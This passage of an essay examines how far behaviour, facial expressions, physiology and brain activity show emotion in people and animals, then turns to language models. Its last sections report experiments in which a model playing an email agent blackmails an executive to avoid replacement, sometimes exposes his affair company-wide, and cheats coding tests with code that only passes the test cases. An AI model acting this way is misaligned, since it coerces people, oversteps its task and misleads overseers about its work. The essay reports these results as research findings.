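If being angry consisted in overt behaviour, or in a tendency towards it, nobody could be angry without the behaviour or the tendency. One clear exception would refute the definition, even an imaginary one, as long as it made sense, because a definition should cover possible cases as well as actual ones. A defender can retreat to the claim that angry people *normally* behave in certain ways, which a single exception doesn't refute. Putnam therefore imagined a whole population of exceptions. He held that the bare statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, not even about what they would normally or probably do.

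The strength of behaviour as evidence of emotion depends on how often real people hide or fake their emotions, so imaginary cases don't weaken that evidence. Putnam's X-world, where people feel pain but never show it, is no reason to trust a groan less.

The man in the earlier example is angry on 100 days out of 1,000, and he slams a door on 30 of those days and on 27 of the other 900. He is angry on 70 of the 943 days when he doesn't slam a door. So if his wife hears no slam, the chance that he is angry falls only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. The absence of a slam is much weaker evidence that he is calm than a slam is that he is angry.

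If he trained himself to slam a door on only 3 of his 100 angry days, while still slamming one on 27 of his calm days, a slam would give his wife no evidence that he was angry. He would be angry on 3 of the 30 days when she heard one, which is 10 per cent again. Acting would have the same result if he slammed a door on 30 of his angry days and 270 of his calm ones. A slam would still be evidence of anger in a neighbour who had never learned to hide anger or fake it.

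## What measurements of people and animals show

Once doctors had found the polio virus, they could use it to correct some diagnoses they had made from symptoms. A similar discovery about anger would help with the employee who smiles while his boss criticises him. If angry people had a pattern of heartbeat or brain activity that other people lacked, an observer could check whether the employee was angry without relying on what his boss had said or on the employee's behaviour.

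Such a mark would have to be reliable, meaning that it usually appears when people are angry, and specific, meaning that it seldom appears when they aren't. Psychologists have looked for one in the face, the body and the brain.

### Scowls and smiles

A scowl is overt behaviour, but it could still serve as a check on a judgement of anger based on slammed doors and insults. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines the widespread belief that a scowl identifies anger, a smile happiness and a frown sadness. It cites a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion.

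Estimates of how often emotions occur with their predicted facial expressions depend heavily on whether researchers count partial expressions. Barrett said that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when angry, according to The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019). An article on Pocket, *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, gives about 35 per cent, but includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that the average co-occurrence of six emotions with their predicted faces was .13 for complete expressions and .23 when they included partial ones.

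These figures concern reliability. Most studies don't report how often people make the same face without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues could give no overall figure for specificity. This gap is serious because a scowl or a slammed door is evidence of anger only if it is more common when a person is angry than when he is calm. If a man without his glasses scowls a quarter of the time whatever his mood, his scowl is not evidence that he is angry.

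People scowl when they are confused or concentrating, not only when they are angry. They also smile for reasons other than happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight produced the kind of smile that psychologists had thought was a spontaneous sign of real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with somebody. In an experiment with preschool children, an adult gave them a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something like broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult, but many looked down and slumped their shoulders.

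Many psychologists hold that anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and surprise are *basic emotions*, each with its own biologically based expression. They can accept most of these findings, because they think an emotion tends to produce a typical facial expression, but that people may suppress it or follow local rules about when to show it. The children with the broken sunglasses are an example.

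Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), who defend basic emotions, replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* that Durán and Fernández-Dols's own data showed a substantial association between emotions and the predicted facial signals. The association was up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects that earlier meta-analyses had found in social and personality psychology.

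Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of .30 between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted face, so differences in feeling account for about 9 per cent of the variation in expression. This is good evidence that anger has something to do with scowling, but the correlation is too weak to judge reliably from a particular employee's face whether he is angry.

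Some of the best-known evidence for basic emotions comes from faces that people made on request. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes how a researcher asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans who saw these expressions recognised them with high accuracy. This is good evidence that the two groups shared some ideas about what grief looks like, but weaker evidence about the expressions grieving people actually make, since people can pose expressions they seldom make spontaneously.

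Even posed faces vary with the situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examines photographs of actors posing to portray emotions in a variety of scenarios. The researchers grouped the photographs using other people's ratings of the scenarios, without imposing the usual emotion categories, such as anger and sadness. On the whole, the groups did not resemble those categories. When the researchers did use the categories, the actors' faces matched some of them moderately well, but not well enough for an observer to identify an actor's emotion confidently from the face.

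### Deciding who is angry in the first place

Low rates of scowling in studies of anger could mean that scowls are a poor sign of anger, or that experimenters are poor at telling who is angry. Suppose a film about an injustice angers half its audience, and every angry viewer scowls and nobody else does. An experimenter who assumes the film angered everybody will conclude that people scowl only half the time when they are angry.

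Barrett and colleagues call this problem a "difficult circularity". Before researchers can test whether scowls go with anger, they must decide which participants are angry, whether by asking the participants, asking other observers, or assuming that a certain film or insult has its usual effect. Barrett and colleagues add that a researcher could define fear as whatever states an electric shock causes, but that this becomes tautological without further constraints. They conclude that studies of the face measure how far people's judgements agree, which psychologists too readily call accuracy.

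Agreement between judgements is informative if they are independent. A participant's report that he is angry, an experimenter's expectation that the film will anger him and a computer's measurement of his eyebrows could each be wrong separately. If all three had agreed nearly every time, it would have been hard to explain except by something they had in common. They agree more often than by chance, which suggests that they are related, but not often enough for any one of them to be used to correct the others.

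### Heartbeats and brain scans

The body seems a more promising place to look for an independent mark, because few people can control their blood pressure at will. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 laboratory studies that measured responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while adults experienced emotions. They asked whether each emotion has a bodily "fingerprint", a pattern that may vary a little but still distinguishes that emotion from others.

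Emotion raised the average of 59.4 per cent of the bodily measures, so it clearly affected people's bodies, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied a good deal between studies. Skinner had already doubted that the responses of glands and smooth muscles could be used to distinguish anger from fear.

Siegel and colleagues think the variation is part of what emotions are. A man may shout, cry, freeze or laugh in anger, and each requires his heart and lungs to work differently. The researchers therefore regard anger as a varied population of episodes that people group together for some purpose. If they are right, a pulse reading may be better evidence of what the man is preparing to do than of which emotion he has. It could still be useful evidence of a tendency he is holding back, but an observer would have to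 decide whether that tendency was an angry one.

Robert Levenson, a psychologist who defends bodily fingerprints, has suggested that laboratory methods may be too weak to produce them. Watching a film clip is a mild experience compared with discovering that one's partner has been unfaithful. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of producing the emotion explained little of the variation. They could not test every explanation of this kind, because very few of the studies had recorded whether participants were suppressing their emotions. They also complain that psychologists have treated repeated failures to find fingerprints as noise, which makes it hard for any evidence to count against the theory.

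One later approach was to look for recurring bodily states without assuming in advance when they would occur. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports a study in which healthy older adults watched short film clips chosen to produce five emotions. These states clustered more in some emotion trials than in others, which gives some support to the view that emotions have distinct bodily patterns. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue or the order itself may have contributed to the result.

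Brain scans have produced a similar dispute. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues compared brain activity in studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. *The embodied brain* reports that every region active in one emotion was also active in at least one other. According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, the researchers looked for areas that responded more to one emotion than to the average of the rest, and still found none specific to a single emotion.

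Each emotion could still have a distinct pattern, just as the word "anger" is easy to recognise even though all its letters appear in other words. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* describes a search for such patterns across many parts of the brain. Its statistical model used 148 studies and correctly identified which of five emotions a study was about roughly 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing.

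That is a real achievement, but the model classified whole studies, each combining results from many people, and it was wrong about a third of the time. It can't yet be used to check whether the silent employee is angry. Barrett and colleagues also point out that the patterns reported for anger or fear differ from one study to the next.

Computers trained to find these patterns may be detecting differences between the stimuli rather than between emotions. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains that scientists start with categories such as anger and sadness, then typically choose films or music that separate them as clearly as possible. The computer learns to tell the resulting scans apart, but the scans might differ because one film has more shouting in it. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test the computer on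 anger that arose in a quite different way, such as from an insult or an unfair bill. If the same pattern kept appearing in such cases, and was absent when people watched the same films calmly, researchers would begin to have a way to identify anger without relying on behaviour or stimulus, as the virus let doctors identify polio without relying on symptoms.

### Two years without emotion words

Barrett and colleagues suggest that psychologists might do better to follow individual people through many situations and combine many weak signs. The staff of the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology had long done something similar with chimpanzees, using only a diary, as Hebb described in *Emotion In Man And Animal*. The colony had 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees, and the staff had watched all but two of them daily for 6 to 19 years.

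For two years, researchers at the laboratory tried to describe the animals' temperaments without using words like "angry" or "shy". They set up a formal experiment to record what the adult chimpanzees did, hoping for an objective account of how they differed. Hebb says they ended up with "an almost endless series of specific acts" in which nobody could find any order. But if someone told a new staff member in ordinary language that one animal was friendly and quick-tempered and another hated people, the newcomer could handle them more safely.

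Hebb concluded that the emotion words described some relation between the acts that was missing from the list of acts. He found a clue to this relation in how the staff used the words *fear*, *nervousness* and *shyness*, which all refer to avoiding things. They spoke of fear when an animal strongly avoided a particular object or place, and of nervousness when it temporarily startled more easily than usual. They called it shy if it avoided a stranger but did not avoid people it knew. So to tell that a chimpanzee backing away from a visitor was being shy, an observer also had to know how it behaved with its keepers.

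Hebb gives the example of two chimpanzees, Bimba and Pati. The staff agreed that Bimba attacked people out of anger and Pati out of hatred. They also thought they could see the difference in the attacks. Bimba seemed to attack openly, after some movement that might have looked like teasing, while Pati seemed stealthy.

The staff's records showed that this was wrong. Bimba attacked without apparent cause more often than Pati did, and fairly often lured an observer within reach by seeming friendly. Some of Bimba's attacks were indistinguishable from Pati's, but the two animals behaved differently the rest of the time. Bimba usually sought people out and liked to be petted, whereas Pati had a long history of vicious attacks and seldom tried to be friendly.

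The staff still thought Bimba was angry, although they had seen nothing provoke the attack. One caretaker said Bimba was "quick to resent slights, or a fancied lack of attention". Hebb admits that the staff first classified the attack as angry and then supposed a provocation to fit. This is very close to the circularity in Skinner's definition.

Hebb answered that the staff did not apply emotion words to everything. They refused to explain the occasional attacks of the chimpanzee Kambi, whom they regarded as a "screw-ball". When Frank, who had always been friendly, spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's arm and then bit it, they discussed the incident repeatedly but never agreed on an emotion. If they had been free to invent a slight whenever they needed one, they could have explained Kambi's and Frank's behaviour as easily as Bimba's.

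These refusals show that the staff followed some rule, but not that the rule picked out anger. The safety of newcomers is better evidence, because a keeper who wrongly expects an animal to be friendly may lose a finger. Hebb gave no figures comparing newcomers who had heard the descriptions with those who hadn't, so we have only his word for how well the descriptions worked.

### Departures from the usual

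In Hebb's view, people recognise an emotion mainly by noticing how an animal or person departs from its usual behaviour. He called some departures, such as a temper tantrum, *primary*, because an observer who sees the pattern clearly can name the emotion at once. Other acts are only *associated* signs. One chimpanzee may scratch itself after a single frustration and have a tantrum after several. Someone who knows this animal will learn to be careful when it scratches, even though scratching is not in itself a sign of anger. Another animal might moan or duck its head instead.

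This answers the problem of the silent employee better than a list of angry acts does. His wife may know that he is furious because he is unusually polite, though the same politeness in another man would mean nothing. The same idea may explain some of the disappointing results with human faces. Hebb complained that psychologists had tested whether people can recognise emotions by briefly showing them a stranger, often in a photograph. Judges who don't know how a person usually behaves have no baseline, so they guess what most people would feel in that situation.

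The most careful test of an associated sign involved a chimpanzee named Soda. Experimenters repeatedly brought a box to her cage and opened it for 30 seconds to show her an object. Some of the objects frightened other chimpanzees, and at first she clearly avoided those. Later she would take the food they offered, walk about ten feet away and sit looking at the infants next door. On any single occasion, this might have been boredom.

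Hebb thought that Soda was afraid, partly because she did this only when the experimenters brought the box. Twice the lid of the box accidentally dropped with a sudden but not very loud noise, and each time she jumped back, although such noises affected her less at other times. A bored animal would have had no reason to jump. The jump was also behaviour, but it was not the behaviour that had led Hebb to suspect fear, so it gave him a partly independent check on his attribution.

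Hebb made only modest claims for this method. He thought that all the varied expressions of rage and fear might lie on a single scale, and that psychologists had no good criterion for deciding which emotions were separate. He suggested that there might be at least three kinds of emotional behaviour (attack, flight and peaceful approach), but said this could only be a guess until somebody understood how the nervous system controlled them.

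### Pessimistic rats and shaken bees

Animal welfare researchers have since developed a test that relies less on knowing the individual. Anxious and depressed people tend to expect the worst when a situation is ambiguous, so an animal's response to an ambiguous signal might show whether it is in a good or a bad state. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl tried this with rats. They taught the rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to avoid an unpleasant noise by not pressing it when they heard another. Some of the rats lived in unpredictable conditions, sometimes with damp bedding or a tilted cage, for example. When the experimenters played tones between these two, these rats were slower to press and tended to press less often at tones close to the food tone.

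Melissa Bateson and colleagues adapted this *judgement-bias test* for honeybees in 2011. The experiment had four steps:

1. They taught bees that a mixture of two smells in the proportion 1:9 meant sugar, and that the reverse mixture, 9:1, meant bitter quinine. The bees learned to stick out their mouthparts for the first and hold them back from the second.
2. They shook half of the bees vigorously for 60 seconds, to imitate an attack on the hive by a predator.
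3. They offered all the bees five mixtures, the two familiar ones and three in between.
4. They compared how often shaken and unshaken bees stuck out their mouthparts.

The shaken bees were more likely to hold back from the quinine smell and from the new mixture closest to it. The difference appeared at that end of the range, so the shaking had not simply made the bees too sluggish to respond to anything.

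As in the experiments with shocks, the experimenters can identify the treatment and the response separately, so the test with shaken bees is not circular. The response has no obvious connection with being shaken, so explaining it by some lasting state of the bee is more interesting than it would be if shaken bees merely stung more. But the test adds only another kind of behaviour. It supports the claim that a bad experience changes how bees treat ambiguous signals, but does not show whether the state behind the change is an emotion.

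Bateson and colleagues also found that shaking a separate group of bees lowered their levels of dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, chemicals that carry signals in the nervous system. This measurement doesn't depend on behaviour. It would be an independent check if we already knew that bees with low levels of these chemicals were in a bad mood, but we would have to learn that from other bees, presumably from their behaviour. Even then, we would know only that the bee's state was bad. The test is not designed to tell anger from fear or gloom, since a pessimistic bee might be in any of these states.

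### States that outlast their causes

The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs (the latter is also one of Barrett's co-authors on the face) proposed in 2014 that scientists look for features that emotional states share across very different species. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species*, they named four in particular:

- *Persistence*: the state outlasts whatever caused it. A hiker's heart may still be pounding long after the bear has gone.
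- *Scalability*: the state can be stronger or weaker, and its effects change accordingly.
- *Valence*: the state is good or bad for the animal, which seeks it out or tries to escape it.
- *Generalisation*: many different events can produce the state, and once it is present it changes responses to things that had nothing to do with the cause. The hiker jumps at a rustling leaf.

These features distinguish an emotion from a simple reflex. Chopping an onion, for example, makes a cook's eyes water but doesn't make the cook jump at noises an hour later. The same features also explain why Skinner's employee, who kicks the cat after his boss criticises him, seems a better example of anger than a man who shoves back when someone shoves him.

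Anderson and his colleagues looked for these features in fruit flies. In a 2015 experiment led by William Gibson, they repeatedly passed a shadow over flies, like that of a predator flying overhead. The flies moved faster and hopped, and the effect grew with more passes. Feeding flies left their food, and the more often the shadow had passed, the longer they took to return. An escape reflex alone would not explain why they stayed away after the shadow had gone.

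The four features do not define emotion on their own, however. Hay fever lasts after the sufferer has come indoors, gets worse with more pollen, is unpleasant, and makes him snap at people who had nothing to do with it. Hunger would pass most of the tests too. And since rage and terror both have all four features, an experimenter still needs something else to distinguish them. But the features do give a reason to believe that the animal has some lasting internal state. Skinner could have listed each delayed return to the food as another effect of the shadow, but a single state that builds up and fades explains all of them more simply.

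In 2025 Isaac Kauvar, Ethan Richman and colleagues published *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience in humans and mice*, a study of persistence in which the human subjects could also describe what they felt. They blew puffs of air at the eyes of mice and of hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Both species blinked by reflex, then kept closing their eyes protectively. In both, a quick burst of brain activity gave way to slower activity that lasted longer. The anaesthetic ketamine shortened the slower activity and reduced the protective eye-closing, but the reflex blink remained. Patients who had found the puffs unpleasant said they minded them less under the drug.

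Of these experiments, this one comes closest to providing an independent check. The experimenters could measure brain activity without asking the patients what they felt or watching their eyelids, and giving the drug changed the brain activity, the reports and the eyelid movements together. The mice could not report anything, but their brain activity and eyelid movements resembled the patients', which is a good reason to think the puffs were unpleasant for them too. This is evidence about unpleasantness, not anger, which seems to require more than an annoying puff of air.

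### LeDoux on freezing

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux objects to inferring animal emotions from such findings. He became well known for studying how rats learn to freeze at a tone that signals an electric shock, and which brain circuits are responsible. Journalists and other scientists often said he had found the brain's fear system. In *Coming to Terms with Fear* (2014), he argued that this description was a mistake for which he was partly to blame. The circuits detect threats and produce defensive responses such as freezing. In his view fear is the conscious feeling of being afraid, and the experiments had not shown that the circuits produce it. He proposed replacing the term "fear conditioning" with "threat conditioning". Barrett makes a similar complaint about the same experiments.

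LeDoux's best evidence comes from people, who can say what they feel. When experimenters show someone a threatening picture too briefly for him to notice it, his palms may sweat and his amygdala, a region important for freezing in rats, may become more active, although he reports no fear. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* likewise describes the amygdala as involved in fear but neither necessary nor sufficient for experiencing it. So if a rat freezes and its amygdala is active, we have two pieces of evidence that its defences are working. We can measure each independently of the other, but neither is an independent check on whether the rat feels afraid.

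Anderson and Adolphs can accept much of this. They distinguish the state that controls behaviour from the conscious experience of it, and claim only that scientists can study the first in animals. Unlike LeDoux, they would call that state fear. Hebb would have agreed with them about the word. He thought that children first learn "fear" as a name for running away and "anger" as a name for hitting and biting, and only later learn to recognise these emotions in themselves by noticing what they are inclined to do. If he is right, an animal that is strongly disposed to flee is afraid in the sense of the word that children learn first, whatever the animal feels.

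LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine argued in 2016 that the dispute helps explain why new drugs for anxiety have been disappointing. Researchers usually test such drugs by checking whether they make rats and mice less timid. If defensive behaviour and felt fear depend on partly different circuits, a drug might reduce the behaviour without reducing the fear. A patient who took it might start going to parties she used to avoid, but feel as frightened there as ever. Her doctor could find this out by asking her, but the researcher who tested the drug on rats could only study their behaviour and brains.

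## What the behaviour and the internal workings of language models show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fluently describe their own fear or anger when asked, which a rat cannot do. But it is hard to know how much evidence these descriptions give that the models have those emotions.

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote. People tend to write angry replies to insults, so a model that predicts well will tend to produce angry replies too. The developers then train it further to write the part of a helpful assistant, who is usually polite.

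Suppose someone asks a model to continue a story in which a boss criticises an employee. At each step the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The chance that the employee's next remark is an insult might be 1 per cent without the criticism and 30 per cent with it. Skinner defined an emotion as a change in the strength of a group of responses. He could only infer that change in a man from how often the man shouted or slammed doors, but a programmer can calculate it in a model. She can also describe the criticism and the insult independently of each other, so her procedure isn't circular.

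The model's developers trained it to reproduce the way people's words depend on their circumstances, so it meets a test of situation and behaviour. Yet hardly anyone would say that the model was angry with the boss. Skinner could point out that a schoolgirl who copies out Franklin's letter isn't angry with Strahan either, because her teacher's instructions control what she writes. But Skinner also thought that adults have learned most of their angry behaviour, so he would need to say which kinds of learning produce anger and which produce only a copy of it.

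### The gaming problem

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks language models raise a special difficulty for anyone who relies on behaviour as evidence. He is discussing *sentience*, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure, rather than anger in particular. In IEEE Spectrum's interview *Worry About Sentient AI*, he argues that if a mouse behaves as though it has feelings, the best explanation is that it does, because nobody has to worry that the mouse has learned what people find persuasive. With a language model, people do have to worry about this, because its training data may well contain everything it needs to persuade them.

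An essay in YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada, describes a "gaming problem", in which a system without feelings games our tests by drawing on human-written text to mimic the behaviour that convinces people that it has feelings. The system can do this without intending to deceive anyone.

An angry reply to an insult is evidence of anger only if a model with a state worth calling anger is more likely to write one than a model without it. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that an insulted model has such a state. If models with the state would write an angry reply 80 per cent of the time, and models without it 20 per cent of the time, an angry reply raises the chance to about 31 per cent. But if both kinds of model have learned from the same text how people answer insults, both may write angry replies 80 per cent of the time, and then an angry reply leaves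 the chance at 10 per cent. A polite reply is equally uninformative if the developers have trained both kinds to be polite.

Training alone could explain why a language model says "I'm furious", and this matters a great deal because we have little else to go on. Children also learn these words from people who are furious, but we don't dismiss what they say for that reason. A child kicks and screams before he can talk, and he has the same kind of body and brain as the people he learned from, so we would have good reason to think he could be angry even if he had never learned the words.

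A system that showed every marker of sentience might do so because it was sentient or because it had learned how to persuade us. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* leaves both explanations open, so the gaming problem does not show that language models have no feelings. Birch proposes looking for "deep computational markers" below the surface of the behaviour.

### What readers attribute to the author

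Readers respond to the words, whatever the words prove. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) tested how far these responses depend on the text and how far on who readers think wrote it. They used 100 short messages of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, choosing the 50 by people and the 50 by the language model GPT-4 that earlier judges had found most human.

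Each participant read five messages and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants that people had written the messages and others that an AI had, whoever the real author was. In the first experiment, they told a third group nothing. The ratings covered overall quality and three kinds of empathy:

- *cognitive*, whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state
- *motivational*, whether the author seemed to want to engage with the friend empathetically
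- *emotional*, whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations

In the first experiment, with 641 participants, GPT-4's messages scored higher than the human messages for cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56) and motivational empathy (4.23 against 3.92). The labels had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had excluded nearly a third of the original participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly, so in a second experiment, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page, next to a picture of a person or a robot. GPT-4's messages again scored higher on both measures, whatever the label.

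The exception was emotional empathy, the only measure of whether the author seemed to feel anything. Who actually wrote the advice made no significant difference to this rating in either experiment, but in the second the AI label lowered the average from 3.41 to 3.08 and also lowered ratings of overall quality. Readers judged understanding and concern mainly by the wording, but when they judged feeling they gave some weight to what they believed about the author. Even so, those who thought the advice came from an AI rated its emotional empathy near the middle of the scale.

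Other researchers have found a larger effect of authorship. Festor and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rubin and others in which participants received replies to their own emotional experiences. They perceived less empathy in replies they thought an AI had written, and given a choice, they would wait longer for a human reply. The participants in the relationship experiments were reading advice to somebody else, so they may have cared less who wrote it.

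Experiments like these show what leads people to attribute empathy, but not when those attributions are correct. If anything, they give us reason not to rely on our impressions, since GPT-4's messages seemed to show more concern than messages from people, who are certainly capable of concern.

### How researchers found "anger" in Claude

To look beyond behaviour, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report the results in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026).

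As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that went with particular emotions:

1. They drew up a list of 171 emotion words, such as "angry", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. One topic was a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. They told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.
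3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, leaving out the start of each story.
4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, and then removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral conversations.

They called the result for each emotion word an *emotion vector*. Suppose the model produced only two numbers for each word of text. If these averaged 6 and 3 in the stories about angry characters, and 6 and 1 across all the stories, subtracting the second pair from the first would give an "angry" vector of 0 and 2. The first number has the same average in both cases, so it doesn't help detect anger, but a high second number suggests that a passage has something in common with the angry stories. The real vectors work the same way but contain far more numbers.

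Banning the emotion word was sensible, because otherwise the "angry" vector might have reflected little more than the presence of the word "angry". Claude had to convey the emotion through the character's actions, speech, thoughts and bodily feelings, and through the circumstances. The vector therefore came from angering situations and angry behaviour together, so the stories alone could not show whether it was connected with each separately.

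The researchers gave the model messages from users that described an event without naming the emotion. The "angry" vector became active when a user wrote that a co-worker had taken credit for his work and got promoted for it, and the "guilty" vector became active when a user had forgotten her mother's birthday. In another test, a user said that he had taken the painkiller Tylenol for his back, and the researchers changed only the number giving the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The vectors were therefore not just responding to emotional vocabulary.

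The "angry" vector was also active in some situations that involved the Assistant, the character whose words Claude writes. In one, a user asked for ways to keep young, poorer players spending on a mobile game with elements of chance. The vector was active while the model reasoned about how this would exploit the players, and less active after it refused. This fits the definition of anger as a response to a perceived wrong quite well, although the wrong was to the players, not the Assistant.

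Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the vectors differed mainly in ways that corresponded to how pleasant and how intense people judge the emotions to be. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, because they thought a simple analysis of the emotion words might show the same thing. The result is evidence that the model has learned how people classify emotions, but not that it has emotions.

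### What happened when they changed the vectors

The researchers tested the connection with behaviour by *steering* the model, which means adding or subtracting some amount of a vector from its activations while it runs. In one scenario, Claude played Alex, an AI that handled a company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace Alex with another system, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, was having an affair.

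Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle 22 per cent of the time. Adding some of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting some of the "calm" vector raised it to 66 per cent. When the researchers subtracted "desperate" or added "calm", the blackmail stopped.

Increasing "desperate" and suppressing "calm" were separate interventions. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report the rise from 22 to 72 per cent correctly, but attribute it to the two combined. The results also come from an early, unreleased version of Anthropic's model. The final version so often treated the scenario as a test that it never blackmailed anyone.

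Adding a little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but adding more made it less common again. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Skinner claimed that damage reinforces an angry organism, so a defender of his definition would expect an angry person, unlike a hired attacker, to do damage even when it brings no other advantage. The model's disclosure looks like a case of this, but the model often did the same when the researchers subtracted a large amount of the "calm" vector, so exposing Kyle was not a sign of anger in particular.

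In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One required it to add up a list of numbers faster than the computer could. Claude sometimes cheated by writing a program that worked only on lists like those in the tests. Across the seven tasks, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers subtracted a large amount of the "desperate" vector, and about 70 per cent of the time when they added the same amount.

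In one case where the model cheated after Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector, its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. When they subtracted the "calm" vector, it broke into capital letters. Someone who judged by tone alone would have missed the first case, just as a customer might miss the anger of an employee who smiles while his boss criticises him. The researchers warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may leave the representations of those emotions in place and teach the model to conceal them. If so, developers who wanted a calmer assistant could make its behaviour less reliable evidence of its internal state. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors directly while a model is in use.

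### Whether changing the vectors breaks the circle

Skinner's charge of circular explanation does not apply to the steering experiments. The researchers had the "desperate" vector before they ran the blackmail scenario, and they could change it without looking at the model's behaviour in it. Adding the vector could have had no effect, but it made blackmail more common. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the increase was not simply a result of interfering with the model or making it more negative.

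The experiments also show two of the links that Lewis's functional definition requires, from situation to state and from state to behaviour. Brain scans have not yet shown these links reliably for anger in people, but in Claude the researchers can measure the state and increase or decrease it.

But the name of the state still comes from human emotion words. If the researchers had asked for stories about "grelling", the invented emotion, they would have got no useful vector, because the model had never learned what the word meant. If they had numbered their vectors instead of naming them, the "desperate" vector would still have raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. Calling it "desperate" adds the claim that it has something in common with human desperation. The tests with situations support that claim to some extent. But the model learned which situations and behaviour go with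 each word from text that people wrote, so we would expect a match whether it had acquired desperation or only an accurate idea of it.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the same method could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness. Suppose that adding a "hungry" vector made Alex book a table for lunch and lose patience with a long email. The experiment would show that the concept of hunger affected how the model wrote Alex's part, not that the program needed food. Anyone who draws a stronger conclusion from the "angry" vector has to explain how anger differs from hunger. They might say that hunger requires a stomach and anger doesn't, but that is a claim about what anger is, and steering experiments can't establish it.

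An earlier study has a similar problem with labels. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, collected about 400,000 short texts and trained small programs to recognise emotion in the activations of several freely available models. Choosing between six emotions and neutral, the best program matched the texts' labels about 81 per cent of the time, but another language model had assigned those labels. Anger and disgust were almost impossible to tell apart. The study shows that these models contain information about the emotional tone of the text they process, as one might expect, since they need it to predict what people will write next.

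### Whether anything lasts

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that the vectors affect what Claude does but deny that this amounts to functional emotion. In their view, emotions do two main things: they help us interpret a situation in light of the context and what we care about, and they reorganise how we deal with it.

They find the evidence for interpretation mixed. Claude flexibly detects what is emotionally significant, but they think a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, because brain activity varies so much among angry or frightened people. This argument is weak because averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ, so the vector's existence does not show that every case of anger looks alike inside the model. A functional definition also does not require emotions to vary in a machine just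 because they vary in people. But their suspicion that the vector represents a concept has other support, including the case of hunger.

Goldenberg and Gross's argument about reorganisation is stronger. When people are frightened, their attention narrows, and they decide faster, remember threatening things better and get ready to act. These changes last longer than a reflex and end some time after the danger has gone. Goldenberg and Gross regard them as part of fear rather than consequences of it. They say that nothing similar happens in Claude, because its calculation has the same structure for every word, and the vectors influence the result only as any other feature of the context does.

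The steering experiments suggest that this is too strong. Adding a large amount of the "angry" vector seemed to disrupt the model's planning as well as change its decision. Subtracting "nervous" made it reason confidently and with few moral scruples. Although the structure of the calculation is fixed, these models have a mechanism, also called attention, that gives more weight to some earlier words than to others. An experimenter could test whether adding the "afraid" vector makes the model give more weight to words about threats, or write less before it decides what to do. It would be premature to rule out such changes. However, the researchers kept adding the vector throughout each scenario, so any lasting effect was due to their intervention rather than to the model itself.

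Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude when nobody was steering it. The emotion vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the next few words. If Claude wrote a story mid-conversation, the vectors followed the characters' emotions and might return to the Assistant's afterwards. By contrast, a person who has just had devastating news stays sad while reading something cheerful.

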